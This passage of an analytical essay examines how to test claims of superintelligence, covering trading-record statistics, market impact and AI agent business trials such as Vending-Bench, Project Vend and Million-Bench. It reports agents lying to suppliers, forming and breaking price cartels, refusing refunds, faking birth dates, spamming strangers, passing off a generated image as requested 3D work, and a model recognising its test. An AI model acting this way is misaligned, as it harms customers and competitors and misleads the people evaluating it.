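*T* is the number of returns in the record, such as 252 for a year of daily trading, and both ratios are for a single period, which is one day in this example. If a record is above the hurdle, rare large losses (negative skewness, *g*<sub>3</sub>) or many extreme values (high kurtosis, *g*<sub>4</sub>) increase the denominator and lower the score. The score lies between 0 and 1, and 0.95 corresponds to the usual 5% standard. An agent with an annual ratio of 3 after one year and bell-shaped returns scores above 0.99 if it was the only trial. If it was the best of 100 trials, it scores about 0.68, well below the 0.95 standard.

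For AI agents, a trial can be a different prompt, a new version of the model or a restart after a bad month. Developers can also test thousands of strategies on past prices before trading. Choosing the best one makes its results on past prices unreliable, but it doesn't bias a live trial that starts afterwards, because those prices played no part in the choice. Historical tests are a further problem for language models, whose training data may include news of what happened next.

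### Smooth profits can hide a large risk

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how an unskilled trader can produce a long record without losses, which looks like strong evidence of skill. The trader sells options that pay the buyer if an unlikely event occurs, such as a sharp fall in share prices. The trader collects small payments, as an insurer does, until the event happens, and then loses everything.

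Suppose an agent with $100,000 wants to gain 5% in a month. It sells 105,000 options at 4.76 cents each, and each option pays $1 if a certain event occurs. The sale brings in $5,000, so the agent has $105,000, enough to pay every buyer. If the event doesn't occur, which has a probability of at least 95.2%, the agent keeps all of it. If the agent repeats this every month and succeeds 48 times in a row, its money grows more than tenfold. The chance of that is about 10%, the same as for the bold gambler. But the agent's record is then four years of identical 5% monthly gains, which have a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

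Foster and Young prove that an unskilled trader can mimic any series of excess returns this way, with a probability of at least one divided by the total excess growth. For example, the trader would have about a 40% chance of matching an expert who beat the market by 20% a year for five years. The deflated Sharpe ratio cannot detect this either, because the disaster has not yet appeared in the returns. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone, so a tester judging an agent also has to see what it holds.

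### Larger sums and more copies

It might seem that an agent able to make $1 million could make $1 billion simply by starting with more money. But large orders move prices. When an agent buys, it uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more, so its own buying reduces its profit. This effect is called market impact, and it approximately follows a square-root rule:

$$I = c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

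*I* is the percentage change in price, *σ* is the share's usual daily movement, *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the total amount traded in a day, and *c* is a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule with eight years of data on every account trading liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 stock records, the exponent averaged 0.489, close to the square root's 0.5, and *c* averaged 0.842.

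Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5%. The share usually moves 2% a day, and investors trade $100 million of it daily. The table uses the Tokyo average for *c* and ignores fees and the cost of selling. The price rises gradually as the agent buys, so the agent's average extra cost is two-thirds of the final price change.

| Size of order | Change in price | Average extra cost | Profit |
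|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 0.04% | $460 |
| $1 million | 0.17% | 0.11% | $3,900 |
| $8.8 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $14,700 |
| $25 million | 0.84% | 0.56% | −$15,300 |

The most profitable order is $8.8 million. Beyond that, each additional share costs more than it is worth, and at $25 million even an agent with a correct prediction loses money. The limit varies between markets. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found a *c* of 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With the lower value, the most profitable order in this example would be about six times as large.

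Greater intelligence may not help much in reducing market impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence that impact is mechanical, meaning that an order moves the price whether or not the buyer knows anything. Sato and Kanazawa found that the exponent relating impact to order size stayed close to a half for individual traders, even though their strategies differed. A clever agent could still look for more opportunities or trade in larger markets. It would also benefit from cheap borrowing, fast connections and better data, which depend on its owner's money and contacts. Market impact is a minor problem for an agent turning $100,000 into $1 million in heavily traded shares. With a target of $1 billion, the test increasingly measures how much money a strategy can absorb and what access the agent has.

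Copies of the same agent create the same problem. If 20 copies each spend $1.25 million on the share in the table, their combined order is $25 million. Each would have made about $4,700 alone, but they lose $15,300 in total. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, too, informed traders' advantage over uninformed ones shrinks as more traders become informed. An AI model might therefore pass an earning test before its release and fail it once thousands of customers are using it, without becoming any less intelligent.

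### A human firm that already passes

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the strongest known example of skill in trading. It averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million (PWL Capital, 2020). Investors received less because the fund charges 5% a year plus 44% of profits (Duprey, 2026, *The Greatest Fund Ever?*), but they still earned about 40% a year.

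Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's returns. An investor making fair bets would have only about a one in four million chance of multiplying their money four million times. The chance is higher if a rising market supplied part of the growth, but still very small. Compensation for ordinary risk doesn't explain the returns either, since Cornell found that the fund tended to move slightly against the usual risk factors. LeCompte notes in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* that Medallion's compound return of 63.3% a year exceeded the 39.8% a hypothetical investor would have earned by always knowing when to be in the market (perfect market timing).

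The Medallion Fund would meet almost any earning threshold stated as a sum of money, yet there is no need to call it a superintelligence. Its software makes the trades, but people build and improve it. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* describes a team with dozens of PhDs. A definition based on earnings can exclude the fund only if it also requires autonomy.

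7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes a description of two of Renaissance's other funds as "nothing out of the ordinary". It also quotes Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Renaissance and attributes Medallion's success to its talent and data, but also to cheap borrowing and the firm's willingness to limit the fund's size. If the same firm can produce both extraordinary and ordinary results, a fund's profits cannot be a simple measure of the intelligence behind it.

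Medallion would still fail Suleyman's test if the deadline were six months, because at 63.3% a year, $100,000 takes 4.7 years to reach $1 million. A small account can grow faster than a huge fund because its trades barely move prices, but a tenfold gain in six months is so far beyond the best known record that a tester should suspect luck or a hidden risk before skill.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check Medallion's figures, most of which became public through Zuckerman's 2019 book. *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC* (Bawa, 2026) found that Renaissance's July 2026 regulatory filing listed 0% of Medallion as valued by independent parties, compared with 99% for its funds that take outside money. Valuation is different from an audit, so this isn't evidence that the returns are false. But an unknown AI company making similar claims would need to offer better proof.

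### Designing a trial that would count

In a convincing trial, the tester fixes and publishes the rules before the first trade: the model version, its instructions and tools, the markets it may use, its borrowing limit, the costs to deduct and the end date. If engineers replace the model or rewrite its instructions after a bad quarter, that counts as a new trial.

The developer also registers every account in advance, including any it later abandons. The more accounts there are, the stronger the evidence must be. Bonferroni's method, one of the corrections that Harvey and Liu describe, divides the 5% standard by the number of accounts. The table shows how long an agent would need, on average, to meet the resulting standard.

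| Registered attempts | Required *t* | Years with a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Years with a Sharpe ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 12.1 | 3.0 |

This correction is too strict if the accounts make nearly the same trades, because 100 near-identical copies amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. Developers will still find the waiting times inconvenient, as few keep a model unchanged for three years. They can shorten the trial by entering fewer accounts, or by building an agent that achieves a higher ratio by making many small, unrelated bets.

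The tester also has to choose the benchmark in advance, since anyone can find a flattering one afterwards. A good choice is a simple program that holds the same kinds of assets with the same amount of borrowing. If the agent doubles its money while this program gains 90%, most of the agent's gain came from the market. To support a claim that the agent is better than people, the trial also needs a comparison with human traders who have the same stake, data and computing budget.

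Finally, an independent auditor checks the deposits, withdrawals and trades directly with the broker. The auditor also needs to see every position held during the trial, in order to find option positions that could wipe out the account. The auditor needs to ask where the agent got its information too, because an unskilled trader can get rich by using a stolen earnings report.

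## What agents have earned in trials

Agents have made steady profits from simulated businesses and, since late 2025, from office vending machines. They have lost money in most trials that required them to beat other traders or sell to strangers. No trial has used a stake as large as Suleyman's or a target of $1 million.

### A simulated vending machine

The first models to run a simulated vending business could handle each step but not a long series of them. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) includes the log of a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could not stock its machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced by email that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and the model sent another email protesting it as an unauthorised charge. A single false belief shaped hundreds of later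 messages in that run. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' work, the same model once tried to contact the FBI because it believed hackers had got into its bank account.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to beat the human baseline on Vending-Bench, in May 2025. Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, Vending-Bench 2, which gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. Without human help, the model finds suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices, while sales vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run ends early if the model cannot pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

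The table gives results for several leading models as of September 2026, from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Elon Musk's AI company makes Grok.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
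| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money 31-fold in a year, well above the tenfold growth in Suleyman's test. But growing $500 is much easier than growing $100,000, and one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. Astra's profit was about $41 a day. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could yield a year-end balance of roughly $63,000. Astra, the best model, reached about a quarter of that.

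Computing for a year's run costs $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, which reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to about $380. Even the lead before computing costs barely exceeds the uncertainty of ±$1,074 that Andon Labs reports for Astra's average.

The newest Claude model, Claude Fable 5.2, did much worse, finishing 12th in November 2026. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports the result from Andon Labs' posts. Fable recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). A model that knew those numbers could calculate the best price without learning anything about customers, but Fable gained little from what it recalled. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions, ordered too little to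 get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its suspicions may not explain the whole result, since the previous version, Fable 5.1, had also finished far behind, with $5,422. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how Fable would treat a supplier it believed was real.

Another simulation raises doubts about what a profitable vending business shows. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. An earning definition would normally exclude such a program as conventional software.

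### Lies and price-fixing

Andon Labs also runs an arena version, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Competition lowered every model's earnings in the September games. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone, while Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less.

In the July games, the models emailed each other under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke, including some it had made while secretly cutting its own prices. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered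 collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

However, Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

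These results matter for any test that requires an agent to earn money legally. Price fixing among competitors is a crime in the United States, so a tester would have to disqualify a real agent that earned its million that way. The tester cannot tell from the final balance which profits came from cartels or lies. Astra's record shows that a model can reach the top of the table honestly.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

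Tests of paid work use real commissions instead of simulated customers. The best known is the Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took the professionals who originally did them more than 6,000 hours in total. The median project took 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

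The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects.

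Part of the rise comes from better equipment. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. GPT-5.5 submitted one attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model the client wanted. Someone had to open the 3D file to catch this.

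The automation rate is a poor guide to what an agent would earn as a freelancer. According to The Decoder, the projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Suppose Fable 5 took every project, spent its full $150 on each and was paid only for acceptable work. With a success rate of 15.8%, it would receive about $95 per attempt and lose about $55 after expenses. If it could predict which projects it would do well and took only those, it would make $450 on each. Choosing projects therefore matters as much as doing them, but the Remote Labor Index assigns the projects. It also supplies the client, and a rejected job costs the agent nothing.

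OpenAI's GDPval has the same limits. It sets professional tasks from major industries, and experts compare the results with human work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in both tests are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital job. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval chooses fields by their share of GDP. They think a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their alternative would give a better idea of where AI is valuable, but it still assigns the tasks.

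Results from an actual workplace are higher but still fall short. The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 65% may not earn 65% of the pay, because a client may pay nothing for a report that is two-thirds right.

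### Live trading

Trading agents don't need customers, so a real-money trial is fairly easy to run. In the autumn of 2025, the research lab Nof1 held a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each received $10,000 and identical instructions to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether such a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance and no training for the task. The contest ended on November 3, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

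| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MAX | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the six entrants turned $60,000 into about $42,300. The season lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. That is far too short to separate skill from luck. Over 16 days, a trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9.6 to reach the usual minimum *t*-statistic of 2, and a higher ratio to allow for there being six entrants.

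The spread of the results supports the same conclusion. The six returns have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If unskilled traders broke even on average and their results varied that much, each would have about a one in four chance of gaining 22% or more, and the chance that at least one of six would do so is over 80%. The calculation is rough because the models' results were probably not independent, but it gives no reason to think Qwen was a skilled trader. The losses are also weak evidence about skill. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others did, so one rise in the market could have caused all three to lose money.

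Nof1 then moved to US shares, mostly in technology companies. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) puts the total stake at $320,000. A student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, lists eight models with $10,000 each and gives the official dates as November 20 to December 3. According to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026), only an early version of Grok 4.2 made a profit. Luck could again easily produce one winner among eight over two weeks. A lucky winner is even more likely if there were more accounts, and $320,000 would fund 32 of that size.

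The models in both seasons are now a year old, and newer ones may trade better. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (July 2026) announced a study of language models as independent currency traders. Currencies don't share the stock market's long-term tendency to rise, so a trader who just buys and holds is less likely to look skilled.

### An office shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent sell real goods to people. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the first phase, published in June 2025, which used a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

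Claudius lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it let staff talk it into discounts and sold tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic reports that one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, though most shopkeepers would have accepted the offer.

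The second phase used newer models and a different organisational structure. Claudius got customer-management software, a second agent acted as chief executive, and a third designed merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Discounts fell by 80%, although the chief executive approved eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued.

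The improvement is real, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the agent. Anthropic changed the set-up throughout, so each change could count as a new trial. The tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. The customers also worked for Anthropic, which built the model, and many had fun testing it. That probably led to both sales and requests for discounts.

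Andon Labs had meanwhile put vending machines in other companies' offices. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, and says that the agents make every business decision but can pay Andon Labs staff to place orders or restock. Charging for this help is a good idea because it makes the agent cover the cost of human labour. Technews reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and staff wages, which an office vending machine mostly avoids.

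### Selling to strangers

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, published in December 2026, is the closest trial yet to Suleyman's test, and it used the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The agents chose what to sell and had bank accounts, payment services, web hosting and email.

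| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses together lost $2,742 before computing costs. Fable could sell, though the ranking obscures this. It took in $697.91, mostly from funeral programmes and from energy-code reports for builders, according to Faisal. The same model had come 12th in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, so a tester who used that benchmark to pick the best salesperson would have overlooked it.

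Fable's problem was the cost of finding customers. Its revenue and the losses Andon Labs lists for each business imply that it spent about $1,710, or $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All of its buyers came through Google ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable would have nearly broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. Fable also had only three days, which is very little time to improve an ad or earn a repeat customer.

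The models behaved differently when rules hindered their work. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which seriously limits an agent that has to open accounts.

The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested in the summer had done worse, with much looser instructions and no ban on contacting strangers. They had no revenue apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails, but their websites attracted only 11 genuine visitors. Most of the agents slept much of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

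The two most active agents caused the most harm. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of job seekers on the website Hacker News and advertised a CV-writing service to them, until one complained publicly of about three messages a day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent the unordered invoices after it reached its email limit, because the payment company would deliver them itself. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive, then decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The researchers stopped both runs, but an owner who glanced at the accounts once a week would have noticed too late.

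### Suleyman's test and what nobody has tried

Metatrends asserts that agents are already passing Suleyman's test, but its evidence is Truth Terminal's meme coin. No audited attempt at the test is publicly known. The table compares the test's terms with those of the main trials.

| Trial | Stake | Time allowed | Target | Human help | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated | One simulated year | Highest balance | None | Simulated |
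| Remote Labor Index | None | 24 hours per project | Work a client would accept | Brief and files supplied | Supplied |
| Alpha Arena | $10,000 | About two weeks | Highest balance | None | None needed |
| Project Vend | Stocked office shop | Open-ended | Profit | Restocking, new tools and redesigns | Mostly office staff |
| Million-Bench | $1,000 | 77 hours | Highest profit | Against the rules, though models asked | Strangers |
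| Bottleneck Labs | $300 | 72 hours | As much as possible | Researchers stopped two runs | Strangers |
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 | A few months | $1 million | Approvals and signatures | Strangers |

Agents have now separately tried most of the steps Suleyman had in mind, which Manifold Markets quotes. They have invented services and advertised them to strangers in Million-Bench, negotiated with simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench, and ordered custom merchandise in Project Vend. No trial has required one agent to do all of this with real money and without a redesign midway.

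Growth is the largest part of the earning definition that trials have not tested. A business that turns $100,000 into $1 million has to sell its first batch, reinvest the proceeds in a larger one and keep finding buyers as the easy ones run out. Three-day trials end before the first reorder, and a single vending machine has no room to expand. Nobody has tested whether agents can succeed repeatedly either. One trial could give ten agents $10,000 each and six months to reach $100,000. It would need the same starting capital as one attempt at Suleyman's test, and each agent would have to reinvest just as often to grow tenfold. The number that succeeded would give a first estimate of how much success depends on luck.

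## Stating what "better than humans at everything" means

An earning test can be specified in one line with a stake, a deadline and a target. The cognitive definition is harder to specify because its best-known versions differ on which tasks count, which humans to measure against and how large the lead must be.

### Four wordings

The oldest version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. But this argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines. A machine that designed AI far better than any engineer but wrote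 novels no better than people do would start the same chain of improvements without meeting Good's definition.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

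Yudkowsky grades performance in each domain separately. A system is strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin. It is weakly superhuman if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Par-human and subhuman performance rank below these grades, and optimal performance, which nothing could improve on, ranks above them. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

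| Version | Tasks | Humans | Margin | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any individual | "Far surpass" | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best brains | "Much smarter" | A few fields |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, unspecified | "Greatly exceeds" | A few domains, and any that are of no interest |
| Yudkowsky | All cognitive domains | All humans | "Significant" | Domains where it is already optimal |

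If a machine far outperforms everyone at 99 tasks out of 100 but loses to a good amateur at the other one, it fails Good's definition and probably passes both of Bostrom's. It also fails Yudkowsky's, because losing to an amateur shows that it was not playing optimally.

The 2014 wording is the most quoted, but it is the loosest in one respect, because it drops the word "best" and a literal reader could therefore compare the machine with ordinary people. It also leaves open whose interest makes a domain "of interest".

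### Tasks with a ceiling

No machine could meet a literal reading of Good's definition, because even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who makes no mistakes. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem with the phrase "practically every", which allows exceptions. Yudkowsky's avoids it by counting optimal play as enough, even when it doesn't beat a human.

Yudkowsky's exemption works only for tasks where someone can prove what the best possible performance is. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 400,000 possible sequences of moves, so a computer can check them all. Nobody can do this for translating poetry. A developer whose system translated no better than a good human could claim that it had reached the limit of the task, and a judge could not prove otherwise.

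Missing information also limits performance. Nobody can predict the flips of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and a superintelligence might be unable to estimate exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. For such cases Yudkowsky falls back on efficiency, which means making no errors that others can predict. A person should not be able to say that the machine's estimate is probably 10% too low because hydrogen is light, since the machine would already have allowed for that. To test for efficiency while the right answer is still unknown, a tester could ask experts to predict the direction of the machine's errors and later check whether they did better than chance.

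Some tasks have a limit on speed. Genewein and colleagues want a superintelligence to finish tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time that a huge team of experts would need, or less. But they point out that experiments on living organisms or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, no intelligence can finish it in six months. Their definition allows for such exceptions only because it covers "virtually all tasks" rather than every task.

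Whether a task has a ceiling can also depend on what counts as part of the task. Nobody can beat a careful tic-tac-toe player within the rules, but Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game could sabotage its opponent.

### Which tasks count

"Practically every field" has no precise meaning until someone lists the fields, and how they divide them can decide whether a system qualifies. Suppose a system far exceeds the best humans in nine fields but fails in a tenth, social skills. It passes in 90% of fields. If the tester splits social skills into negotiating, teaching, comforting, leading and joking, the same system passes in 9 of 14, or 64%. Bostrom's 1998 definition avoids this particular ambiguity because it explicitly includes social skills, so the system fails however the tester divides them. But the definition also includes general wisdom, which has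 no accepted test.

The definition also has to specify which tasks count as cognitive. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, takes perception and planning as well as hands, so a tester has to decide whether a system without a body has failed this task or is exempt from it.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists several tasks that people cannot do at all but specialised AI could already do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. If these tasks count, the human score on them is close to zero, and a single one can make a machine look thousands of times better than people on average. If they don't count, the definition leaves out abilities that might matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues make the seemingly sensible suggestion of limiting the list to tasks of "current and future human interest",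 or giving other tasks less weight. However, nobody can list today the tasks that will interest people in fifty years.

### Which humans

No one is the best in the world at everything, so a system that equalled the top expert in each of fifty fields would be far more capable overall than any person who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues say this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their full superintelligence. It would not meet Good's definition, because it would only equal the top expert in each field, not surpass them.

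The standard is higher still if the machine has to beat people working together. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that an agent combining all existing AI abilities would on average outperform any single person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. One person can learn only a few fields, whereas humanity can give each problem to a specialist. The argument relies on averaging across problems. The combined agent would clearly not have met Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities.

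AI safety writers discussed the same distinction online in January 2026. One proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds humanity as a whole, because people had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that were merely very good at some tasks. People could still control a system smarter than any individual, at least one copy at a time. Others wanted to keep "superintelligence" for its original meaning and use a more specific term for weaker systems.

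The most useful objection was that "overwhelming" does not describe intelligence. Whether an AI could overwhelm humanity depends partly on human defences, so the same system might qualify in a careless world but not in a well-defended one. The proposed term therefore moves away from the cognitive definition towards one based on power, under which a system qualifies if it could overpower or disempower humanity, regardless of how it thinks or earns money.

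Participants also disagreed about which machines to compare with which humans. If a million copies of a model coordinate closely, it makes little sense to measure one copy against one person. The most cautious approach compares all machine intelligence with all human intelligence. Even this overstates what humans can do, because people rarely coordinate well enough to use more than a fraction of what they collectively know.

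The test is much harder to pass if the humans are well coordinated. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. If the commenter is right, an ideally organised group of experts would achieve far more than real groups do, and the "well-coordinated" teams in Genewein and colleagues' definition would be much harder to beat than any existing institution.

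Bostrom does not count existing institutions, such as companies and the scientific community, as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but he argues that they are not intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The same objection answers the claim that markets are already superintelligent, because nobody can hold such a conversation with a market.

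Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative that needs neither a human score nor a margin. A system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. A tester could give the system a set of research problems, then repeat the trial with a thousand experts free to correct it and see whether the results improved. A weak system should not pass, because the experts could ignore it and solve the problems themselves.

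This "human obsolescence" definition sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people might still be able to improve on a machine's work long after it had surpassed them. The authors decided against using it, partly because the name is misleading. Even if people could no longer improve the system's thinking, someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

### How much better, and in what way

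None of the four wordings puts a number on "far", "much", "greatly" or "significant". A number would also need a specified measure. Suppose the best doctors diagnose 98% of cases correctly and a machine diagnoses 99.8%. The machine is right 1.02 times as often, which sounds trivial, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes, and a patient would care about the mistakes. In other tasks the natural measure might be speed, cost or the share of games won, and a machine could be "ten times better" by one measure and barely ahead by another.

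Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each better than humans in a different way. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum. If it ran a thousand times faster, it could do about six months of full-time work in an hour. It would win any contest with a tight deadline. Without a time limit, it would do no better than an ordinary person who worked for long enough, so it might never produce a proof that requires exceptional talent. Whether it meets the cognitive definition therefore depends heavily on time limits.

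A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Under the forum's entry *collective superintelligence*, their overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This form does best on work that divides into parts. It has less advantage in looking up a fact on the internet, an example from *Superintelligence 5*. Someone who worked ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. Large organisations can also be slow to think. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, a single employee responds, following procedures that the company may have taken months to work out.

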